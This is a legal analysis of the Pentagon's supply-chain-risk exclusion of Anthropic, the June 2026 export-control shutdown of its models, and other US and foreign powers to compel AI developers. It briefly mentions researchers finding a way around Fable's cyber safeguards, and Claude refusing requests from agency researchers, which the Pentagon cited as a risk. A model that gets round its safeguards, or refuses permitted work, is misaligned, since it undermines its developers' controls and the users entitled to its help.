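The D.C. Circuit panel had shown some sympathy for the Pentagon's position in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

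In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The case depended mainly on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA, which the majority read as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostility or bad faith.

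Training counts as manipulation under that definition because developers use it to control what their models will do. Mondaq reports that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even without later access to the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates. Both courts accepted that Anthropic has no access to installed models. Lin concluded that this ruled out the most serious danger the Pentagon had alleged. The appeals court's reasoning did not depend on that danger, because Anthropic had already influenced the model before delivering it.

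The majority relied on two pieces of evidence that the risk was real. Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency, evidently in the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic, as Steptoe describes it, had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the record Lin examined. The refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, not the national-security one, and Anthropic had helped to resolve them. On the military operation, Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier. The record did not show what the concern was. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael himself described the use in a memorandum as "clearly permitted" by the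 terms. If the appeals court had the same incident in mind, its reading was much more favourable to the government.

The majority, however, asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, so it did not have to decide which account was more convincing. The Pentagon had said that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, which is a reasonable fear about any language model that can refuse requests. It is harder to say whether that fear justifies excluding one developer, because other companies' models also refuse some requests.

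The majority also held that courts should resolve ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This deference is easier to challenge than deference on the facts, because Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) generally requires courts to decide the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable one.

#### The missing notice

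The Pentagon did not give Anthropic the advance notice that FASCSA requires. The company received a notice on 4 March, after the exclusion had taken effect, and the written determination behind it on 19 March. The majority treated the failure as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. It also found that the Pentagon had shown, as required, that no less restrictive alternative was available. On the constitutional claim, it held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough.

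The government can point out that it later considered Anthropic's objections. By 4 June it had ruled on the company's request for reconsideration and kept the exclusion in place. But an official who has publicly called his decision "final" is unlikely to reverse it in the middle of a lawsuit, so the outcome is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard the objections before deciding. The Pentagon also gave up its main technical claim once Anthropic had answered it in court. If courts excuse missing notice whenever the official seems certain, the notice requirement will have the least effect on the officials who are least willing to listen.

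#### The First Amendment claim

The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against it, but found no connection between the two. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and was entitled to do so. Hegseth's ultimatum makes this plausible. It is harder to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's public statements among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk.

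### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. According to Steptoe, she read FASCSA as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, so a supplier that openly insisted on its terms would not be a supply chain risk under either statute.

The structure of the definition supports her reading. Sabotage is hostile by nature, and the next item in the list is expressly malicious. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" would mean other kinds of tampering. The majority's definition also makes much of the list unnecessary, since a person who sabotages a product or adds a hidden function is already controlling it. Legislative history may also support her. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court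 for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The majority's best reply is that Congress had section 3252 as a model and changed its wording, replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate. The word "maliciously" also applies to only one item in the list.

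However, the change to "any person" does not settle the case, because it widens the group of people who can pose a risk but leaves open what they must be doing. Its purpose may have been to spare an agency from proving that a saboteur works for a foreign government. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" matters more to what conduct is covered, but "manipulate" can mean either skilful handling or underhand interference. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, although the text does not rule out the majority's.

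### How both rulings can be in force

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Lin's injunction covers Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the designation under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under FASCSA, which Lin's injunction does not cover. According to Steptoe, the court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The Pentagon can therefore obey both courts by leaving the section 3252 designation unenforced and acting under FASCSA.

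This is how the rulings apply to some common situations:

| Situation | Position under the two rulings |
|---|---|
| A company uses Claude to carry out a Pentagon contract | The Pentagon can forbid it under FASCSA |
| The same company uses Claude only in its payroll office | Its Pentagon work does not by itself make this unlawful |
| A defence contractor sells Anthropic office equipment | Hegseth's attempt to forbid this is blocked |
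| A civilian agency wants to keep using Claude | Trump's order cannot stop it, but the agency may choose another supplier |

Lawyers disagree about how much contractors need to do now. Mondaq advises that they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer instructs them to in writing. The Pentagon usually posts such orders on the government's contractor database and adds them to individual contracts. Bidders then have to make a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring that they will not use the excluded products in the work. National Law Review more cautiously advises companies on defence programmes to treat the exclusion as already in force.

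The Pentagon has added to the confusion. Earlier in the year it asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it set 30 September as the deadline for ending all activity involving the company, but by 19 October it had not posted a formal order on the database. It also suggested that contractors could not use the products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, which Steptoe thinks may exceed what FASCSA allows.

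The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the two courts considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted and whether it gave Anthropic a fair hearing. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, the two appeals courts would disagree about the government's motive, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the dispute.

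### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. The party asking usually has to show that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings or raises a question of exceptional importance, and Anthropic claimed both.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic made four arguments:

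- that the majority had stretched a statute about hostile actors until it "presumptively reaches every government contractor"
- that Hegseth had bypassed the notice and response that Congress required
- that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on due process
- that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation

The argument about notice may have the best chance of interesting other judges, because it does not require them to second-guess the Pentagon about military risk. In the Hesai case, the same circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two cases concern different statutes, but the full court could reasonably want to explain why that difference matters.

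Most outside support has gone to Anthropic. The briefs filed for it before the ruling came from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute, among others. Alan Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act was largely even-handed, also filed one. The docket appears to list only one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. On 20 October the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national-security officials and Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The number of briefs matters little in interpreting a statute, but the views of Panetta and the former officials carry some weight on whether the exclusion helps national security.

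The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. It can argue that the ruling concerns an unusual dispute over one contract term and few suppliers will be in Anthropic's position. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the full court declined such requests.

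The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December. Even if the petition is granted, the exclusion would remain until the full court suspended it or ruled against the Pentagon, so contractors could face the same restrictions for many months afterward.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

Every AI developer controls its model through training, and nearly all train their models to decline some requests. If training counts as manipulation whatever the motive, every developer that sells to the government meets part of the definition of a supply chain risk. Mondaq concludes that safety guardrails and contractual limits can also qualify if they might deny the government a function it needs.

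Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI hosts its model itself and can block requests as they arrive, which gives it more control during an operation than Anthropic had over a model installed on government systems. The Pentagon has accepted this arrangement, and nothing suggests that it wants to exclude OpenAI. But it had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions, and under the majority's reading its acceptance did not prevent it from later treating them as a risk.

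The reading could extend beyond AI. Suppose a company sells the Army drones whose software prevents them from flying near airports. The limit is sensible and the company means no harm, but its software controls the product and denies the Army a use that might be lawful in wartime. If the company refused to remove the limit, an official could make much the same case that the Pentagon made about Claude. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, calls the decision troubling and warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

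The statute still requires an agency to find a significant risk, decide in writing that exclusion is necessary, and conclude that no less intrusive measure would work. The agency also loses the product, which is a real disadvantage if the product is good. But the majority did not enforce the statute's requirements strictly. It accepted a thin explanation of the alternatives and excused the failure to give notice, so a supplier that sets conditions now has to rely largely on officials' restraint.

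One practical argument for the majority's approach is that a model's refusal to help in the middle of an operation does the same damage whether its developer was hostile or cautious. A military that could exclude only malicious suppliers might have to tolerate unreliable suppliers' models inside other companies' products until it had rewritten every contract. This argument supports a power to remove unreliable products, but Congress could grant that power without putting a cautious developer in the same legal category as a saboteur.

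### Is exclusion a form of compulsion?

Defenders of the Pentagon argue that nobody forced Anthropic to do anything. The America First Policy Institute, responding to Lin's decision, said that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier whose product is critical to a mission. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government, like a private buyer, may generally decide whom it deals with. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

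Exclusion differs legally from a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act, which might have required Anthropic to supply Claude for uses it opposed. If excluded, the company loses sales but keeps its model, its two limits and its other customers. A developer whose main concern is that its model never be used for mass surveillance would much prefer exclusion.

But an exclusion goes further than a decision not to buy, because it also stops other companies from choosing Claude for their Pentagon work, even where it is the best tool and the department's lawful uses would never come near either red line. It is also an official finding that the supplier is a danger, which can worry customers who have no connection with defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to raise concerns after the orders of February and March. The company estimated that, if the measures stood,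 it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight, because her preliminary injunction had been in force since 26 March.

Hegseth's original order came closer still to compulsion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon and offer Claude through their cloud services. If they had obeyed its ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic, the company might have struggled to serve its civilian customers at all. A supplier in that position could keep its red lines only by risking its whole business, and many companies would give in. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban.

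The Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers lets it stop buying Claude, which neither side disputed. That right could also justify a contract term requiring contractors to use models without limits like Anthropic's, since a buyer can specify what it wants. But it does not explain why the Pentagon needed to find that Anthropic endangered national security. That finding needs its own evidence, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it based on refusals by a version of Claude that the Pentagon was not using and a disputed account of one conversation.

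## Which other national-security powers reach AI developers?

The government has several other powers over AI developers, but most of them do not let it use a model in ways the developer forbids. Export controls can stop a company from offering a model, and surveillance law can make it hand over customers' data. A few older statutes let the government take over a factory or use an invention without permission, but they are poorly suited to software.

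| Power | What it makes a developer do | What the government needs first | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Withhold a model from foreigners unless it has a licence | A decision by the Commerce Department | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, formally; it invites developers to give early access | The developer's agreement | Yes, though the terms are secret |
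| Surveillance orders | Help collect particular people's communications | A court order, or a directive under a programme a court has approved | Warrants for chat records; directives are secret |
| All Writs Act | Help carry out an existing court order | A judge's order in a pending case | No public example |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Fill a military order or lose control of its plant | A presidential determination | No public example |
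| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Accept money instead of an injunction | Nothing | No public example against a developer |
| Emergency economic powers | Stop dealings that involve foreign interests | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Yes, to restrict investment in Chinese AI |

### Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce usually publishes its controls, but it can send one company an "is-informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce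 has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Wilfully ignoring one is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, days after it released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart with strong hacking abilities. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

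The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that it uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

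Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also part of the department. He also said that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026).

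On 26 June Commerce eased the controls, letting approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

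#### Was it a lawful export control?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had not previously used either ground to control the use of an AI model.

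The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Commerce could answer that Chinese intelligence officers do not sign up under their own names, so a narrower order would have been easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for checking users' identities, but a weaker one for shutting out Anthropic's foreign engineers, whose identities the company already knew.

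Using a model remotely probably does not count as an export either. The customer sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought the department lacked that power. Courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law, so the advisory opinions are the better evidence.

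The government could reply that access may gradually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, from which experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code. The regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of extraction is probably not enough to make access to a model an export.

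The other reply concerns the model's output. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the overall legal framework "facially plausible" partly for this reason, though he wrote before the letter became public. But the letter controlled the models themselves and named no outputs, and a control on attack code would not explain why a foreign customer could not use Fable to summarise a contract.

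Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from the ordinary statute on challenging agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and invoked the major questions doctrine, according to War on the Rocks. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on the letter.

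Commerce has since issued a rule, effective on 19 November, that removed the Biden administration's control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which Commerce had already said it would not enforce. The rule also expanded chip controls to address remote access to computing power, requiring licences for chips that go into certain data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce may therefore need another private letter to restrict a model in future, unless it writes a new rule.

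An export control cannot make a company serve the Pentagon or delete a clause from its usage policy, but it can give officials leverage, because a company that has lost its main product will concede a lot to get it back. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. But the commitments Anthropic made to end the shutdown concerned security, and none of the public ones involved its limits on weapons or surveillance.

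### Early access to new models

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

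Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the framework as a source of licensing power. Commerce can still use any power it has under another law, because the order leaves agencies' existing authority untouched. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that felt forced into the programme could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

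Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the government's actions since June amount to licensing. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, and said the government had requested this. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a full release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with a different outlook, makes much the same argument. Kessler strengthened that argument when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's route.

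The comparison with licensing is imperfect because no statute in the United States makes it an offence to release an unapproved model, and OpenAI called its limited preview a "short-term step". No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request, so the consequences of refusing are unclear. But Fable had recently been shut down, and an executive would have been reckless to ignore that. For models with strong cyber abilities, a request is probably close to a requirement in practice.

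The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. A formal licensing system would at least have published standards and a way to appeal. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, that the framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers in the programme could also share models with foreign governments. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, subject to court review.

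Early access does not, on its face, let the government use a model in forbidden ways. Under the order, access should be subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", which could include limits set by the developer. Testing a model's hacking ability is also different from using the model in an operation, but it is unknown whether the secret framework separates the two.

### Orders to assist

#### Surveillance orders

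Surveillance statutes can require companies to help collect communications. Under a criminal wiretap order, a provider must give the technical assistance needed to intercept messages with minimal interference to its service. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, officials can direct a provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect a foreign target's messages. A company can challenge such a directive in the secret surveillance court. Yahoo challenged directives under a predecessor law in 2007 and lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

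An AI company that stores customers' conversations is probably a provider under these laws. Investigators already use ordinary warrants to get chat records. It would be harder to use a surveillance order to obtain a model such as Claude for analyzing intelligence, because the statute compels help with *collecting* a target's messages and an agency would use the model mostly to read messages it already had.

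An agency might instead direct a developer to search its customers' conversations. In 2016 the press reported that Yahoo had secretly scanned all its customers' incoming email for a pattern the government supplied. A similar order could make an AI company use its classifiers to scan all its users' conversations. That would come close to the surveillance Anthropic refuses to support, although the search would have to be for particular targets and the government would not get general use of the model.

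The law also limits how much disruption an order can cause. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that a company did not have to comply with an FBI demand to listen to conversations in a car through the car's built-in emergency assistance system, because the eavesdropping disabled the service the customer had paid for.

#### The Apple cases

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. In United States v. New York Telephone Co. (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how burdensome the order was and whether the FBI needed the help. It noted that the company was a public utility and regularly used the same recording devices itself.

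The FBI tried to extend this precedent in two cases about locked iPhones. In October 2015 prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a court to make Apple extract data from a drug dealer's phone. The phone ran an older operating system that allowed Apple to do this, and Apple had helped with about 70 others. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused on 29 February 2016. He held that Congress had considered what assistance technology companies owed investigators and had not imposed this duty, so prosecutors could not use a general statute to impose it. He also thought the request would burden Apple unreasonably.

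The other case followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people in December 2015. The FBI had a phone one of the attackers had used for work, and feared that ten wrong guesses at the passcode would erase it. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing software that would disable the erase feature and let a computer enter guesses quickly. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It argued that the order was an excessive burden, would endanger other customers, and compelled speech by making engineers write and sign code.

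The Justice Department replied that Apple was rich and had designed the obstacle. In a footnote it suggested that if Apple did not want to write the software, it could hand over its source code and the electronic signature that makes iPhones trust an update. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said an outsider might be able to open the phone. A week later it said it had succeeded, and withdrew its request. It also dropped its appeal in Brooklyn after someone supplied the passcode. No higher court has decided which magistrate was right.

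Retraining a model to stop refusing would be a much larger job than the one Apple faced. The FBI would also have to show that it needed a particular developer's help, which is difficult when other models are available.

The Act's greater limit is that courts can use it only to support a case already before them. An investigator with a warrant for a suspect's laptop could at least ask a judge to order a developer to help. A general planning a drone strike, or an intelligence unit scoring a million residents from purchased data, has no court order for the Act to support.

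### Taking property or using it without permission

#### Section 18 of the Selective Service Act

Section 18 of the military draft statute lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" from any company able to make them, if he decides that national security requires prompt delivery. If the company refuses, or will not deliver the required kind or quality, he may take immediate possession of its plant and have the government run it. The government must pay fair compensation. Executives who wilfully refuse risk three years in prison. A separate statute gives similar powers in wartime or when war is imminent.

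Unlike an export control, this power would let the government use a model as it wished, because an agency running the facility would not need the developer to waive its usage policy. But it is unclear whether a hosted AI service counts as a "material", as it is under the Defense Production Act, and "article" is not a much better fit. Because Claude is a commercial product, the Pentagon would also have to argue that it was ordering a military version and that Congress had authorised that version for the armed forces alone. That argument is more plausible for a model built for classified work than for the one the public uses.

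An AI company is also harder to seize than a factory. The section lets the president take a plant owned by the company that refused, but much of Anthropic's computing runs in data centres owned by Amazon and other companies, which have refused nothing. The section does not let the president conscript engineers, though that matters less for a finished model that needs no retraining.

#### Government use of patents and copyrights

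Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and without declaring an emergency or issuing an order. The owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction. The rule also protects contractors who use the invention or copyrighted work for the government with its authorisation.

Section 1498 does not require anyone to hand over a copy of a model. It also does not cover trade secrets, and AI developers keep their best models' weights secret. It is unsettled whether weights, which a computer produces during training, qualify for copyright. An agency that has never had a copy of a model could therefore do little with this power.

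The Pentagon's position is different because a version of Claude already runs on its systems and Anthropic cannot switch it off. If officials kept using that copy after the licence ended, or for surveillance that the licence forbade, a copyright claim would bring Anthropic only money, not an order to stop. Section 1498 removes the remedy that an ordinary software company would want most, though it does not make a forbidden use proper. A claim for breach of contract would usually bring only money too. A developer that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, can still cut off access in practice.

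#### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Biden administration used the law to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Using it to limit foreign access to American models would be harder, because it protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify.

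Using IEEPA to compel an American AI developer would be a long stretch. The Act contains the words "direct and compel", and the government could argue that the developer's foreign shareholders supply the necessary foreign interest. But shareholders do not normally own a company's assets. Congress also allowed outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved. The Supreme Court's rejection of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 makes judges less likely to find a power to commandeer domestic software in the same Act.

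### The Steel Seizure case

The president might try to take a model without relying on any of these statutes. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills this way on 8 April 1952, when a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. He told his commerce secretary to run the mills, and the companies sued. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not let him seize private property to keep production going.

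Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two seizure statutes available to Truman, one of which was section 18. Justice Tom Clark voted against the president largely because Truman had not followed the procedures Congress had set.

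The same reasoning would count heavily against an order to seize Claude. Congress has set conditions for taking over military suppliers, and in 1953 it let the Defense Production Act's separate power to requisition property expire. A president who ignored those conditions, even during a war, would be acting in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

Youngstown gives less protection when officials can point to a statute that arguably applies, because the dispute is then about what the statute means. This is why the June letter cited the 2018 Act and Legion challenged the reading of that Act. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's order transferring frozen Iranian assets because IEEPA authorised it. It also upheld the suspension of Americans' claims against Iran, which no statute expressly authorised, because Congress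 had long accepted such settlements.

### Compensation for takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This can apply to software even if the government takes no physical object. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government can take them by disclosing or using them if the owner reasonably expected it to keep them confidential. Secret model weights seem to qualify as trade secrets. Owners can also recover losses from a temporary seizure, as a coal mine's owner did in 1951 after the government ran the mine for several months during the Second World War.

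An owner can claim compensation for a lawful taking but cannot stop it. Payment often comes years later, and courts usually base it on the market value of what the owner lost. If the Pentagon copied Claude's weights, kept them secret and used them only on classified systems, Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else, so a court might award little more than a licence fee. A company's refusal to help with mass surveillance has no market price, so Anthropic would probably get nothing for the loss of its red line.

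The government would be even less likely to have to pay for an export control, because courts rarely treat a ban on selling to certain buyers as a taking. Anthropic lost nineteen days of Fable's revenue in June and would have had a weak claim for compensation, and its customers would have had a weaker one. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government, which had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for war, owed nothing to a customer that lost its contract as a result, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

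## What can governments outside the United States compel?

China, Britain and France all have laws that could make a domestic AI developer work for the state, and some of their provisions go further than the Defense Production Act. The European Union's own institutions can mostly only make requests. The limits on these powers are general, such as proportionality, a judge's approval or compensation, and are much stronger in some countries than in others. None of the powers comes with a list of AI uses that the state must avoid.

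### China's duty to assist intelligence work

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask organisations for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", in the translation used by the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. The Chinese verb translated here as "ask" can mean either "request" or "require". The agencies need only a lawful intelligence task, not an emergency or a court order.

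American surveillance statutes mostly compel help with collecting messages. China's duty to assist its intelligence agencies has no such limit. Article 22 also requires the agencies to use science and technology to improve how they screen and analyse intelligence, which is what they would use a language model for. An agency could plausibly ask a developer for access to its model, or for a version that does not refuse its analysts. The law's requisition clause lists vehicles, communications tools, sites and buildings but not software, so a demand for a model would have to rest on the general duty to assist.

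Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. The law does not make clear whether merely declining to help counts as obstruction. When foreign governments cited the law against Huawei, the company relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law did not authorise officials to order backdoors in telecoms equipment. The law's text partly supports that view, because the duty is to help "in accordance with the law" and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights.

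A company has little means of enforcing the narrower reading. Article 27 lets it report abuses to the authorities, who must investigate and tell it the result, but the law provides no way to appeal a request in court. Because of the duty of secrecy, a developer also could not safely reveal that it had received a request. The text shows that the duty is broad, but outsiders cannot see how often the agencies use it or whether companies ever refuse.

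### China's defence mobilisation law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, with effect from 1 October. The law governs how the state turns civilian resources into military ones. It now has a provision promoting the use of advanced technologies in mobilisation, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The April draft, hosted by NPC Observer as *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), gives more detail on how the powers would work, but the adopted law has two more articles and some different wording.

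Under the draft, the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are under threat. If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to the committee at the same time. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concludes that the revision probably lets China use the law short of war, but the 2010 version already made that possible by allowing the executive to act on a direct threat. The draft does widen the trigger by including "development interests", a term that could cover a trade embargo and that China's 2020 defence law had already adopted.

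The draft mentions software but not AI models. Once the state mobilises, companies that supply technology, data or software to military manufacturers would have to meet those manufacturers' needs first. Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the legal system therefore treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets to mobilise. This is a fair account of the law, but it is not evidence that the army has used Kimi.

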